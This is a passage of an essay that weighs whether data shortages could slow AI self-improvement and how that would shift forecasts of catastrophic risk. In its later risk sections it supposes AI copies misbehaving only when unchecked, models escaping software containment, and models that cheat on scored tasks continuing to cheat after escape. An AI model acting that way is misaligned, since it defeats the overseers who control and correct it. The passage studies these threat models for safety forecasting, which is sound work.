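*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tried the first approach in biology. AI agents received the records that scientists had when making 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and had to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. According to Reilly and colleagues, one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge they needed, which suggests a lack of training more than a lack of capacity. However, a hint may remove the hardest part of the task, because much of a scientist's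 skill lies in noticing which fact matters.

Jaffe and Sherburn got a similar result without hints. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, and it began to predict results and set conditions for abandoning a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, instructions to explore for longer and repeated criticism from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. So prompting alone isn't enough, but these results don't show what training could do.

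An agent in *ResearchGym* (2026) once beat the solution from a paper that ICML, a leading AI conference, selected as a Spotlight in 2025, although agents in general did so unreliably. Even one success is evidence that agents can do that task, and reinforcement learning works by making rare successes more common.

A few researchers have tried to train research judgment directly. According to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), the start-up Inherent used reinforcement learning to teach a 27-billion-parameter model to choose valuable experiments, and the model then beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at replicating scientific papers. If this result holds up, it is direct evidence that research judgment can be trained. But the company is describing its own product, and replication is easier to score than original research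 because the correct result already exists.

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a book. The model earned a higher reward the more its plan helped to predict the chapter the author wrote. Readers preferred the trained model's chapters to the original model's about 65% of the time. So a developer can train a model on a task with no right answer. But this reward comes from human books, so it favours plans that lead to what a human author would write rather than to something better.

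For choosing research questions, the main obstacle may be finding a grader. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. They kept only the pairs on which researchers had strong opinions after discussion. Even on those pairs, they estimated that researchers would agree with one another 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

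Developers can improve on a weak grader by taking a majority vote of several. If seven independent judges are each right 77% of the time, their majority is right about 95% of the time. Judges who are right 60% of the time would need a panel of about 65 to do as well. A vote among copies of one model helps less, because the copies share many of the same errors.

Kirgis and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. The AI reviewers in their study found many of the same faults as the human experts, which suggests that models can judge research better than they can do it. A reliable reviewer could supply the reward for reinforcement learning. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so the study couldn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

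Showing that models cannot learn to choose good questions would require a serious attempt to train one to do so, using a grader that experts trust, and seeing it fail to improve. None of these studies did that, and Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training models directly even to plan experiments, which is an easier skill. The most trustworthy way to grade a model's choices would be to see whether the research turned out to be useful. That can take weeks or months in AI research, and many years in fields such as medicine, where the argument from practice is strongest.

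## Whether each step beyond human level costs more than the last

Once machines surpass the best human experts, they have to make their own harder training data, and each more capable generation needs harder data still. That will probably slow progress, but how much depends on whether the extra work grows with each step. If it stays the same, AI takes longer to reach superintelligence but can still improve faster and faster. If it grows quickly enough, each step takes longer than the last and superintelligence could be decades away, although nothing would cap AI below it. The extra work is probably close to constant where a computer can check results, and more likely to grow where better ideas take longer to test. The best available measurements of AI's effect on its own development don't separate the effect of data from that of computing power.

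### Dearnaley's cost law

Roger Dearnaley gives the main argument for a growing burden in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*. To get past an IQ of about 240, the furthest he thinks a model could extrapolate from human text, developers would need new text written by simulated people at that level. He works out its cost as follows:

1. A model needs at least 2.4 times as many parameters to simulate an IQ of 240 as to simulate an IQ of 100. Dearnaley suspects it needs more, but uses 2.4 to be generous.
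2. According to the scaling law for pre-training, a model 2.4 times as large needs 2.4 times as much text.
3. Each token takes 2.4 times as much computing power to write, because the model that writes it is 2.4 times as large.

The new text therefore costs 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76 times as much as the original Internet would have cost if simulated people of average intelligence had written it. The cost of supplying training text for a mind k times as capable grows as k², so a tenfold increase in capability would multiply the cost by 100. AI companies got the original Internet almost free because people had already written it.

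Dearnaley thinks a different kind of AI would face much the same problem. To reach its full ability, it would need a culture developed by minds as capable as itself, just as a gifted child needs teachers and textbooks. He expects the amount of knowledge in that culture to grow as something between k and k². Since each piece takes k times as much effort to produce, the total effort grows as something between k² and k³. For k = 2.4, k³ is 13.8. These estimates exclude physical experiments, although he finds it highly implausible that simulated scientists could do without them.

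Each step can need more computing power than the last without taking longer, because the supply of computing power grows too. Dearnaley assumes that the supply grows k-fold at each step, just enough to run the more capable minds at the same speed as the old ones. The computing power needed grows by a factor of k², so each step takes k times as long as the last. The table shows how much this increase in time depends on his assumption about hardware, for steps of k = 2.4.

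| Growth in computing power per step | Length of each step relative to the last, if cost grows as k² | The same, if cost grows as k³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold (Dearnaley's assumption) | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 5.76-fold | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 10-fold | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 20-fold | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Dearnaley says the assumption is almost certainly false at first. He expects more capable designers to increase computing power exponentially, and then the cost law wouldn't prevent acceleration. His assumption describes a later stage, when chips are near the physical limits of what a given amount of matter can compute and adding computing power means covering more of the planet with chips and power stations. Even for that stage, he admits to "cherry-picking the exponent of a hard-to-predict power law" to get an interesting result, and notes that his title includes the word "May".

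He still suggests that the law could prevent a runaway within a few years of human-level AI. But he also says that computing power could still be growing much faster than k-fold then, so his argument is weakest for the period that matters most to forecasters.

He also argues from history. Human technology has advanced faster and faster, but the population has grown too. His impression is that the number of human lifetimes lived between major advances has stayed fairly constant. If so, the acceleration came from having more minds at work, and AI could repeat it only by running more copies, which requires more hardware or models that need less compute.

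The k² law also applies when people supply the training text. Training a model k times as large on k times as much of that text takes k² times as much compute, and AI companies have made that kind of increase many times. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to write a token and six to learn from one. If it writes each token once, producing the text therefore adds about a third to the compute needed for training, whatever the model's size.

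Making data would become a growing share of the cost only if better models had to generate more tokens for each one they kept. They might have to discard more failed attempts or reason at greater length about each problem. Dearnaley doesn't argue that this would happen, but it is plausible because useful practice problems have to be hard for the model that attempts them.

### Above the human-quality ceiling

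Forethought argues that each step beyond human level takes roughly as much effort as the last. Below the "human-quality ceiling", the level of the best data people can readily supply, developers can filter web pages, pay former bankers to build financial models, and have AI reproduce complicated software that people wrote. Above it, AI must use time and scarce computing power to work out better demonstrations than any it has seen, and design tasks that teach it to write better software than anyone has written.

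Forethought doesn't think progress stops at human level. A human expert can already build a reinforcement learning environment around a task they can't do themselves, and if a model succeeds at the task, the record of its work is training data from above human level.

In Forethought's example, AI with a supply of human data would take 4 months to get from human level to somewhat superhuman, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. A shortage of that data might stretch the two stages to 6 months and 1.5 months. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second stage still takes a quarter as long as the first. Neither stage can draw on human experts, so Forethought sees no reason for their absence to slow the second stage more than the first.

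This shows that losing the experts is about equally bad at every stage, but not that the work AI does in their place stays equally hard. Forethought accepts that acceleration depends on how much harder each set of improvements is than the one before, and it bases its expectations about this on past progress in AI software. But that progress happened while developers could still collect better data from people.

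Go is the clearest case where the work of generating and checking training data doesn't grow as the system improves. AlphaGo Zero used the same number of simulations to choose a move however well it played, and using the rules to identify the winner took no more computation. Mathematics is similar, although harder theorems may need longer proofs. Business strategy is probably different, because a more capable system that plans twice as far ahead may have to wait twice as long to find out whether its plans worked, and extra computing power can't shorten the wait.

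Forethought also describes how the ceiling could have the opposite effect. Data may have been getting gradually harder to improve as it approached the ceiling. Past trends would then already include a small slowdown every year. Once AI had passed the ceiling, these slowdowns would end and progress would accelerate more than the trends suggest. Forethought thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, because constructing data is a different activity from collecting it. It adds that data in many fields has been close to the ceiling for some time, so if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

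### The paradigm tax

Forethought's second reason to expect delay is the "paradigm tax", its term for the extra work of learning methods that people have never written about. It expects this to matter from around "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI would then be faster, more numerous and better read than the researchers, but would still need much more data than they do to learn anything new.

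AI would make up for this weakness partly by learning from what humans have written about current methods. A model learns about the Transformer far more from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs than from the original paper. If AI invents a better method, there won't be a similar body of writing about it. Adding a few AI-written papers to the next model's training data wouldn't help much, because the model needs to see the idea used in many different settings. Physicists understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917, and AI might similarly invent a method before it can use it well. AI could therefore fall behind human researchers in using the methods it invented, even if it matched them on the methods it learned from human writing.

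AI could generate millions of examples of the new method in use, but that takes computing power. It could avoid this by sticking to familiar methods, but then it might miss the best ideas. Human researchers face a similar problem, since nobody has much experience with a newly invented technique. Forethought expects AI to become much better than people at dealing with this problem, because thousands of copies can practise a new technique at once.

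In Forethought's account, the tax stays about the same for each new method until AI learns efficiently enough not to need many examples, and then it disappears. But it might rise first, because most human writing about Transformers would still be useful after a small change to the design, while much less of it would help with an entirely different kind of network.

A reader commenting on Forethought's article raises a more serious problem. The reader argues that acceleration may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because judging which research is promising in a fast-moving field means learning from few examples. If that is right, AI would have to reach this efficiency before an intelligence explosion could help it do so. Forethought would presumably reply that the speed and number of AI systems can compensate for less efficient learning, but nobody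 has tested how far.

Forethought would be surprised if the ceiling and the paradigm tax together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This estimate is a judgment, not a model output, and it excludes the time needed to automate AI research before the explosion can begin. Forethought thinks a lack of data might significantly delay that automation. Tom Reed puts more weight on this earlier stage. According to Transformer, he is certain that a lack of data will hold back an intelligence explosion, because AI needs data to learn how to do the research that would start one.

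### How much a growing burden matters

Suppose that without any data problem each step in AI progress takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The number is only an illustration. If the first step takes one unit of time, all the steps together take

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.7) = 3.3.

If every step takes 50% longer, the total is 1.5 / (1 − 0.7) = 5. If the burden is instead multiplied by g at each step, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.7g), provided 0.7g is less than 1.

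| Burden of making data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 3.3 |
| Constant 50% | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 5 |
| Grows 1.2-fold per step | 1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 6.25 |
| Grows 1.43-fold per step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| Grows 2-fold per step | 1 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.74 | 3.84 | No limit |

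Progress still accelerates below the threshold of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Above that, each step takes longer than the last. No real process could complete infinitely many steps, so the totals only show how long the acceleration could last before something else limited it.

Even a burden that doubles at every step delays progress but does not cap it. Ten steps would take about 70 times as long as the first step alone. If the first step took six months, all ten would take 35 years, compared with 19 months if there were no burden.

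Early progress would be a poor guide to which row of the table applies. AI with a burden that grows 1.2-fold per step would stay ahead of AI with a constant 50% burden for the first eight steps, although it would take longer in the end. The ratio of each step's duration to the previous step's would be better evidence. This ratio is 0.84 with the growing burden and 0.7 with the constant one, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data after two or three steps.

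The table also applies the burden to all the work, but making data is only part of it. Transformer has reported guesses that about 20% of AI companies' computing power goes to generating data. Suppose that data accounts for 20% of the first step and that only this part has a burden that doubles each time. The first six steps then take 1, 0.84, 0.78, 0.82, 0.96 and 1.21. Progress speeds up, levels off and then slows down, so acceleration today doesn't rule out a data burden that will end it later. AI companies could get an earlier warning by tracking now the share of the work spent on data, which in this example rises from 20% in the first step to 33% in the second and 50% in the third.

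### When a data shortage becomes a computing shortage

Forecasters often describe acceleration with a number r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simplest version, AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. Each doubling of efficiency lets AI work twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. It therefore takes

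2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, close to the example above. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and there is no acceleration.

Forethought says r may be lower than past progress suggests, because some new methods only show their full benefit in larger training runs, and runs could not grow much during a software intelligence explosion. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast without larger runs, the estimate of r should be halved, and a fall from 2 to 1 would remove the acceleration. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly block an explosion, but it classes the problem as a shortage of computing power, not data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an even lower estimate, because it finds that limited computing power cuts the returns to research about threefold,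 to below 1.

So an intelligence explosion could fail even if Forethought is right about data. Once machines make their own data, a shortage of data is also hard to separate from a shortage of computing power, because making data uses computing power. A chip that spends an hour generating practice problems can't spend that hour testing a new algorithm. Dearnaley measures the work of making data entirely in computing power, while Forethought treats the same kind of work as a problem of data quality. Their disagreement comes partly from this difference and partly from their assumptions about software. In Dearnaley's example, efficiency and hardware together would have to improve 8.2-fold per step for each step to take 0.7 times as long as the last. If hardware were fixed, nearly all of that improvement would have to come from better software.

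### Estimates of the whole loop

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that even a steady pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but sees no sign of runaway improvement.

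One way to interpret his estimate is to give a self-sustaining loop a strength of 1, meaning that each gain in AI's ability leads to another of the same size. A loop 5 to 10 times weaker would have a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Each gain would then lead to another 10% to 20% as large, and all the later gains together would add only 11% to 25% to the first. AI would still help build its successors, but the gains from that help would soon fade without more chips, money and people.

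Naam illustrates the estimate with a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* describes the paper as the work of the Elasticity Institute, a recently formed group of economists. In a note for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call its numerical estimates very loose and a first draft. The least certain part is how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and Naam's conclusion depends heavily on it. The two authors list data among several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fizzle out, but they find no overwhelming evidence for any of them and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

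A few weeks after Naam's essay, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

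The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where a shortage of demanding data should matter least. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

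Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be the most useful part for judging whether data is becoming harder to make.

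METR's result counts against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration. It is still compatible with a weak loop, because doubling the pace once doesn't guarantee that the next doubling will come sooner. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Naam estimated whether one improvement would lead to another at least as large.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why even one doubling of the pace of progress takes a lot of help from AI. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square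 root of the work, so speeding it up 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to about 10 times for today, because faster progress has already used up more of the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

AI has to help more at each step just to maintain the new pace, because ideas get harder to find. This is true whatever data the models learn from.

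Forethought roughly estimates that at AI-human parity, the work available for research would increase tenfold, software progress would be about three times as fast, and overall progress would be about twice as fast. Those numbers are close to Cotra's. If both are right, Anthropic's models may already be helping about as much as Forethought expects at the start of a software intelligence explosion. In that case, the paradigm tax should begin to show as AI invents more of the methods it uses.

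METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. Research compute, which companies use for experiments and for generating data, is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

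If progress tripled while research compute stayed on its old path, the work done by people and AI must have grown 7.4-fold. If research compute also tripled, work would only have to triple. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. But research compute includes both experiments and data generation, so even with this correction we can't tell how much compute it takes to generate data.

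The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers an explanation that does involve data. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. After each change, progress was roughly steady at the new pace. If this explanation is right, moving from human text to checkable tasks sped up AI progress once and didn't start a compounding loop. That would be mildly encouraging about the cost of machine-made data, since progress became faster as developers relied on it more. However, people could still set and check most of those tasks.

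*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes testing these explanations directly, by measuring how much of the improvement in AI software comes from data and by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. To measure the disagreement between Dearnaley and Forethought, researchers would also have to repeat the data experiment at several levels of AI ability and see whether the computing power needed for each further improvement grew faster than the other costs.

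## How a data limit would change forecasts of risk

A limit on data would do more to change when the dangers of AI arrive, and in what order, than to remove them. Much of the harm people fear doesn't require AI far better than the best humans. It could come from huge numbers of cheap copies working at about the human level, or from AI that is superhuman at breaking into computers and mediocre at most other things. Someone who starts to believe in a limit has reason to lower their estimate of the risk, but perhaps by only a few percentage points. In late 2026, however, several prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates for superintelligence earlier.

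### Four cases

Loss of control means AI systems pursue their own aims and people can't stop or correct them. Misuse means people use AI to do harm, for example by attacking a power grid. Concentration of power means a small group uses AI to rule without needing many other people's cooperation. The table shows how these risks and the timing would probably differ between four cases.

| | Cap near human level | Slower progress | Superhuman only where a program can check answers | No lasting limit |
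|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of general superintelligence | Never in one model, perhaps in a large group of copies | Years or decades later | Only once AI masters the slow fields too | Possibly within a few years |
| Speed of change | Fast while copies get cheaper | Gradual | Very fast in software, slow in medicine | Could keep accelerating |
| Warning time | Short for human-level AI, since it may be close | Longer, if the delay comes early enough | Short for hacking, longer for biology | Months to a few years |
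| Loss of control | Possible through numbers and speed | Possible, with more time to prepare | Most likely through computer systems | Most likely overall |
| Misuse | Widespread, as the best models become cheap | Grows steadily | Worst in computer security | Severe, but few people have the best models at first |
| Concentration of power | Favours whoever owns the most chips | Rivals have time to catch up | Favours those who control software and networks | Greatest, because a small lead grows |

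*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes three dates that "arrival" could mean: when AI gains an ability, when it changes the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. A data limit could move these dates by different amounts. If AI needs years of practice in factories and laboratories before it can replace the people there, its physical effects will come years later. But the point of no return may not be delayed if AI can reach it through computer networks, money and persuasion. People who judged the danger by watching factories would then overestimate how much time they had.

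### If ability stops near the human level

Dearnaley says his argument about the cost of harder data somewhat lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, or at least of runaway self-improvement. The argument doesn't change his forecast for the period up to shortly after AI becomes capable enough to transform the economy. He imagines that people would then have many AI workers that are far better than humans in some respects but, overall, only noticeably cleverer than the cleverest person who ever lived. Science and the economy would grow very fast, but each further step in intelligence would take longer than the last, so machines wouldn't become vastly more intelligent than people within months.

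Some sceptics of AI extinction risk use the possibility of a limit differently. They concede that a superintelligence with the goal of eliminating humanity would succeed, but they reject the claim that almost every path leads to extinction and only a narrow one to survival. They argue that surpassing the top 0.1% of human ability may require something nobody has discovered yet, and that self-improvement may be extremely hard. They also distinguish extinction from a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, which they accept AI could cause without being superintelligent.

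This argument is a good reason to doubt that extinction is nearly certain, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Unknown obstacles might lower someone's estimate from 95% to 50%, which would still be alarming. The sceptics' concession about mass death also means that a cap protects people mainly from the most extreme outcome.

The usual reply to both views is that human-level AI would be nothing like a few more clever people. Genewein and colleagues quantify this in an argument they call cognitive industrialization. They suppose that the best models stop improving and estimate the effect of falling costs alone. Each year, better chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better software cuts the computing needed to run a model of given ability to about a third. Together, these cut the cost of the same AI work at least fourfold every year. At a fourfold fall each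 year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and $950 in ten.

Prices to customers have recently fallen faster, by 13-fold a year on one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. At that rate, the billion-dollar job would cost less than $1,000 in about five and a half years. If spending on chips also keeps growing as it has, the effective supply of computing will grow about tenfold a year. In ten years, the world could run 10 billion copies for each one it can run now, more than one for every person alive. Genewein and colleagues warn that the real figures may be lower, since more advanced models may need much more computing power and companies may use much of the new supply for research.

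A cap on model ability could make misuse a greater risk than steady progress would. While models keep improving, a bank can defend itself with a better model than most criminals can afford. If the best models stop improving, criminals eventually get equally capable ones for a few dollars.

Running many copies of one model has mixed effects on the risk of losing control. The copies share the same aims, so if one would seize power given the chance, most of them probably would, and they could cooperate more easily than human conspirators. But overseers would also have far more behaviour to examine. If a developer runs a million copies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day, overseers who check 1% of them should catch about one case a day. They might catch none if the copies misbehave only when nobody is checking.

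Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running more copies of an AI can make up for a limit on what each copy can do. Adding agents solves many problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as more are added and may stop. He also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship were steady, doubling the tokens would increase experiments by only 7%.

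That is a good reason to doubt that a million copies of a present-day model would add up to a superintelligence, but it is much less reassuring about the harm they could do. Testing a million computers for known weaknesses, or holding a million fraudulent conversations, divides well among copies.

Understanding AI's 2023 essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* makes the best case that a data limit would keep power spread out. Like *Limits to Learning*, it predicts that AI will level off on many tasks at the frontier of human knowledge and then depend on trial and error. It adds that organisations keep much of what they know to themselves, so rocket companies will have the best AI for designing rockets, and armies, which won't share what they know with a rogue machine, will have the best AI for designing weapons. On this view, no single system could overpower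 all the others.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* the essay criticises, replied that a cleverer designer can avoid much of the trial and error by choosing designs that work even if some measurements are slightly wrong. This would help more in engineering than in war or business, where opponents react.

The essay's point about scattered knowledge is a good argument against one machine knowing everything, but a group could take power with machines that know much less. If every developer's models level off at the same ability, whoever can run the most copies gets the most done. Genewein and colleagues observe that an AI chief executive or politician could in effect talk to every employee or voter, without layers of managers in between. A ruler with millions of obedient AI officials would need the consent of far fewer people than any ruler in history.

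### If progress is only slower

A delay reduces the risk mainly if it comes before AI can outwit the people who oversee it. Suppose researchers need six more years to learn how to control AI that is cleverer than they are, and AI would otherwise reach that level in three. If a data shortage delayed that level by four years, they would have enough time. If the shortage only slowed progress from that level to superintelligence, they would still be three years late, even if it added forty years.

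Dearnaley's delay would mostly come after AI has surpassed the cleverest people, because in his account human text and extrapolation take AI past that point before costs begin to grow. Forethought's delay would also come late, but it would be short. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. If an explosion took ten months instead of five, governments would have hardly any more time to act.

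Slow progress just above the human level could still be valuable. While AI is only slightly more capable than its overseers, either side might win a contest between them, and a failed escape attempt would warn everyone else. But staying in that range for longer also prolongs the risk, so the benefit of extra time depends on how well people use it for safety research. If the chance of a disastrous loss of control is 3% a year, it adds up to 26% over ten years. If safety research halves the yearly risk every two years, the total is only 11%.

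Slower progress also gives governments more chances to intervene. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown among the things that could hold AI back, perhaps after an accident, military abuse or a public backlash. They expect competition between countries to work against such a slowdown. A long delay would let more companies and countries catch up with the leader. That would make it harder for one group to dominate, but more developers would have to agree before any slowdown could work.

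### If AI is superhuman only where a program can check the answer

This case is closest to the present. AI proves theorems that mathematicians failed to prove for decades, but AI agents still make poor research decisions when nobody scores their work. Computer security is one of the fast fields, because an attack clearly succeeds or fails. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. Such flaws let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it.

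Whether such skill helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on the steps that AI can't speed up. Suppose both sides find the same 1,000 flaws, and a hospital repairs 95% of them within a month. An attacker may need only one of the remaining 50. AI can write a repair in minutes, but somebody at the hospital has to agree to switch the machines off and install it. In the longer run, defenders have an advantage of their own because they can search a program for flaws before releasing it.

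People will probably get more warning before AI can invent a new pathogen than before it can break into most computers, because biological weapons research is slower. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that the model's original ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor, and laboratory experiments take time whether a person or an AI plans them. The extra warning offers less protection against a model that helps a novice follow known methods, because that takes no original ideas.

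Developers contain AI largely with software, such as access limits and monitoring programs. A model with uneven abilities, superhuman at security but poor at strategy, might escape these restrictions and then act ineptly. A clumsy escape would give developers a useful warning that they wouldn't get from a better strategist. But poor judgment also makes AI more likely to do serious damage unintentionally, and models that learned to cheat on scored tasks may keep cheating after they escape.

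Much of safety research is slow to check, which is the most worrying feature of this case. A program can measure whether a change makes a model better at mathematics, but not whether the model will stay honest once it is more capable than its overseers. Genewein and colleagues call a broader version of this the evaluation problem: developers lack the fast tests of general ability and safety, valid even for superhuman systems, that they need to keep improving AI safely.

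*我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article by 张 for a Chinese financial news site, reports comments by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. Schulman thinks that deciding what people want from AI will be the last part of the work left to humans. He says teams that refine models need many staff because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. If AI made research on AI capabilities ten times as fast and research on safety twice as fast, one year would bring ten years of progress in capabilities and two in safety.

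The danger of uneven AI abilities also depends on how long the unevenness lasts. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering that makes large groups of AI chips work together. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't dramatically change the nature of the models. If he is right, AI could stay uneven for a long time.

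Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But, like Forethought, he expects a better learning method to be useful in every field, so skill at AI research alone would soon improve AI's other abilities. For example, researchers worked out how to train reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the models are now useful in many other fields.

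Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that someone first has to turn vague aims into measures that a model can't cheat on, and that this is most of the work of building general AI. Patel suggests testing how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. The video game test is practical and comes close to measuring the ability that models lack, which is learning from few examples. Every model would probably fail the relativity test for now, so researchers couldn't use it to tell which changes help.

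Neither test would measure how well AI works outside a computer. 张 reports that Beren Millidge, who has argued that better data explains most "algorithmic" progress, was asked what would best explain the absence of an intelligence explosion by 2036. He answered that AI might excel on every benchmark but be kept from becoming established in the real world by a gap between simulation and reality.

### If there is no lasting limit

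Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. At that pace, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to 18 months of progress at the old pace. If a government took a year to pass a law, the models it was written for would be out of date by the equivalent of six years. Everyone would also have little time to react to a warning.

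Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) argue that companies are not on track to make automated AI researchers safe, and that using unsafe ones to build their successors would be extremely dangerous. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and maybe the system itself. Theft would prevent a one-country monopoly, but it would add another place where people could lose control of the AI.

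### A worked example

How much a data limit lowers the overall risk depends on how likely each case is and how dangerous it would be. The numbers here are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to no lasting limit, 30% to slower progress and 20% to a cap, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, 10% and 5% respectively. The total is

0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 14%.

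The same person then finds the argument for a cap more convincing and moves 20 percentage points from "no limit" to "cap". The total becomes

0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%.

A large change in beliefs about data has lowered the estimated risk by three percentage points. The drop is 20% of the difference between the risk without a cap and the risk with one, so it depends on how dangerous capped AI would be.

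| Risk under a cap | Total before the change of mind | Total after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 9% | 4 |
| 5% | 14% | 11% | 3 |
| 10% | 15% | 13% | 2 |
| 15% | 16% | 15% | 1 |
| 20% | 17% | 17% | 0 |

Anyone who takes the argument about cheap copies seriously will choose one of the lower rows, where the dispute about data hardly affects the total. Even if a cap made AI completely safe, the total would fall only to 9%, because cases without a cap would still be possible.

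The example leaves out uneven progress. Suppose that, before the change of mind, half of the 50% for "no limit" should go to AI that is superhuman only in checkable fields. If that case carries a 10% risk, the total falls from 14% to 11.5%. If it carries a 30% risk, because the AI's abilities are so far ahead of safety research, the total rises to 16.5%. The risk from uneven AI therefore matters as much as whether there is a cap, and people have argued about it much less.

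Whether data is a limit matters more when the risk without a limit is higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If the risk is 50% instead of 20% with no limit, and 5% under a cap, the same change of mind lowers the total risk from 29% to 20%, so good evidence of a cap would be very good news for someone as worried as Christiano.

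### How forecasts have moved

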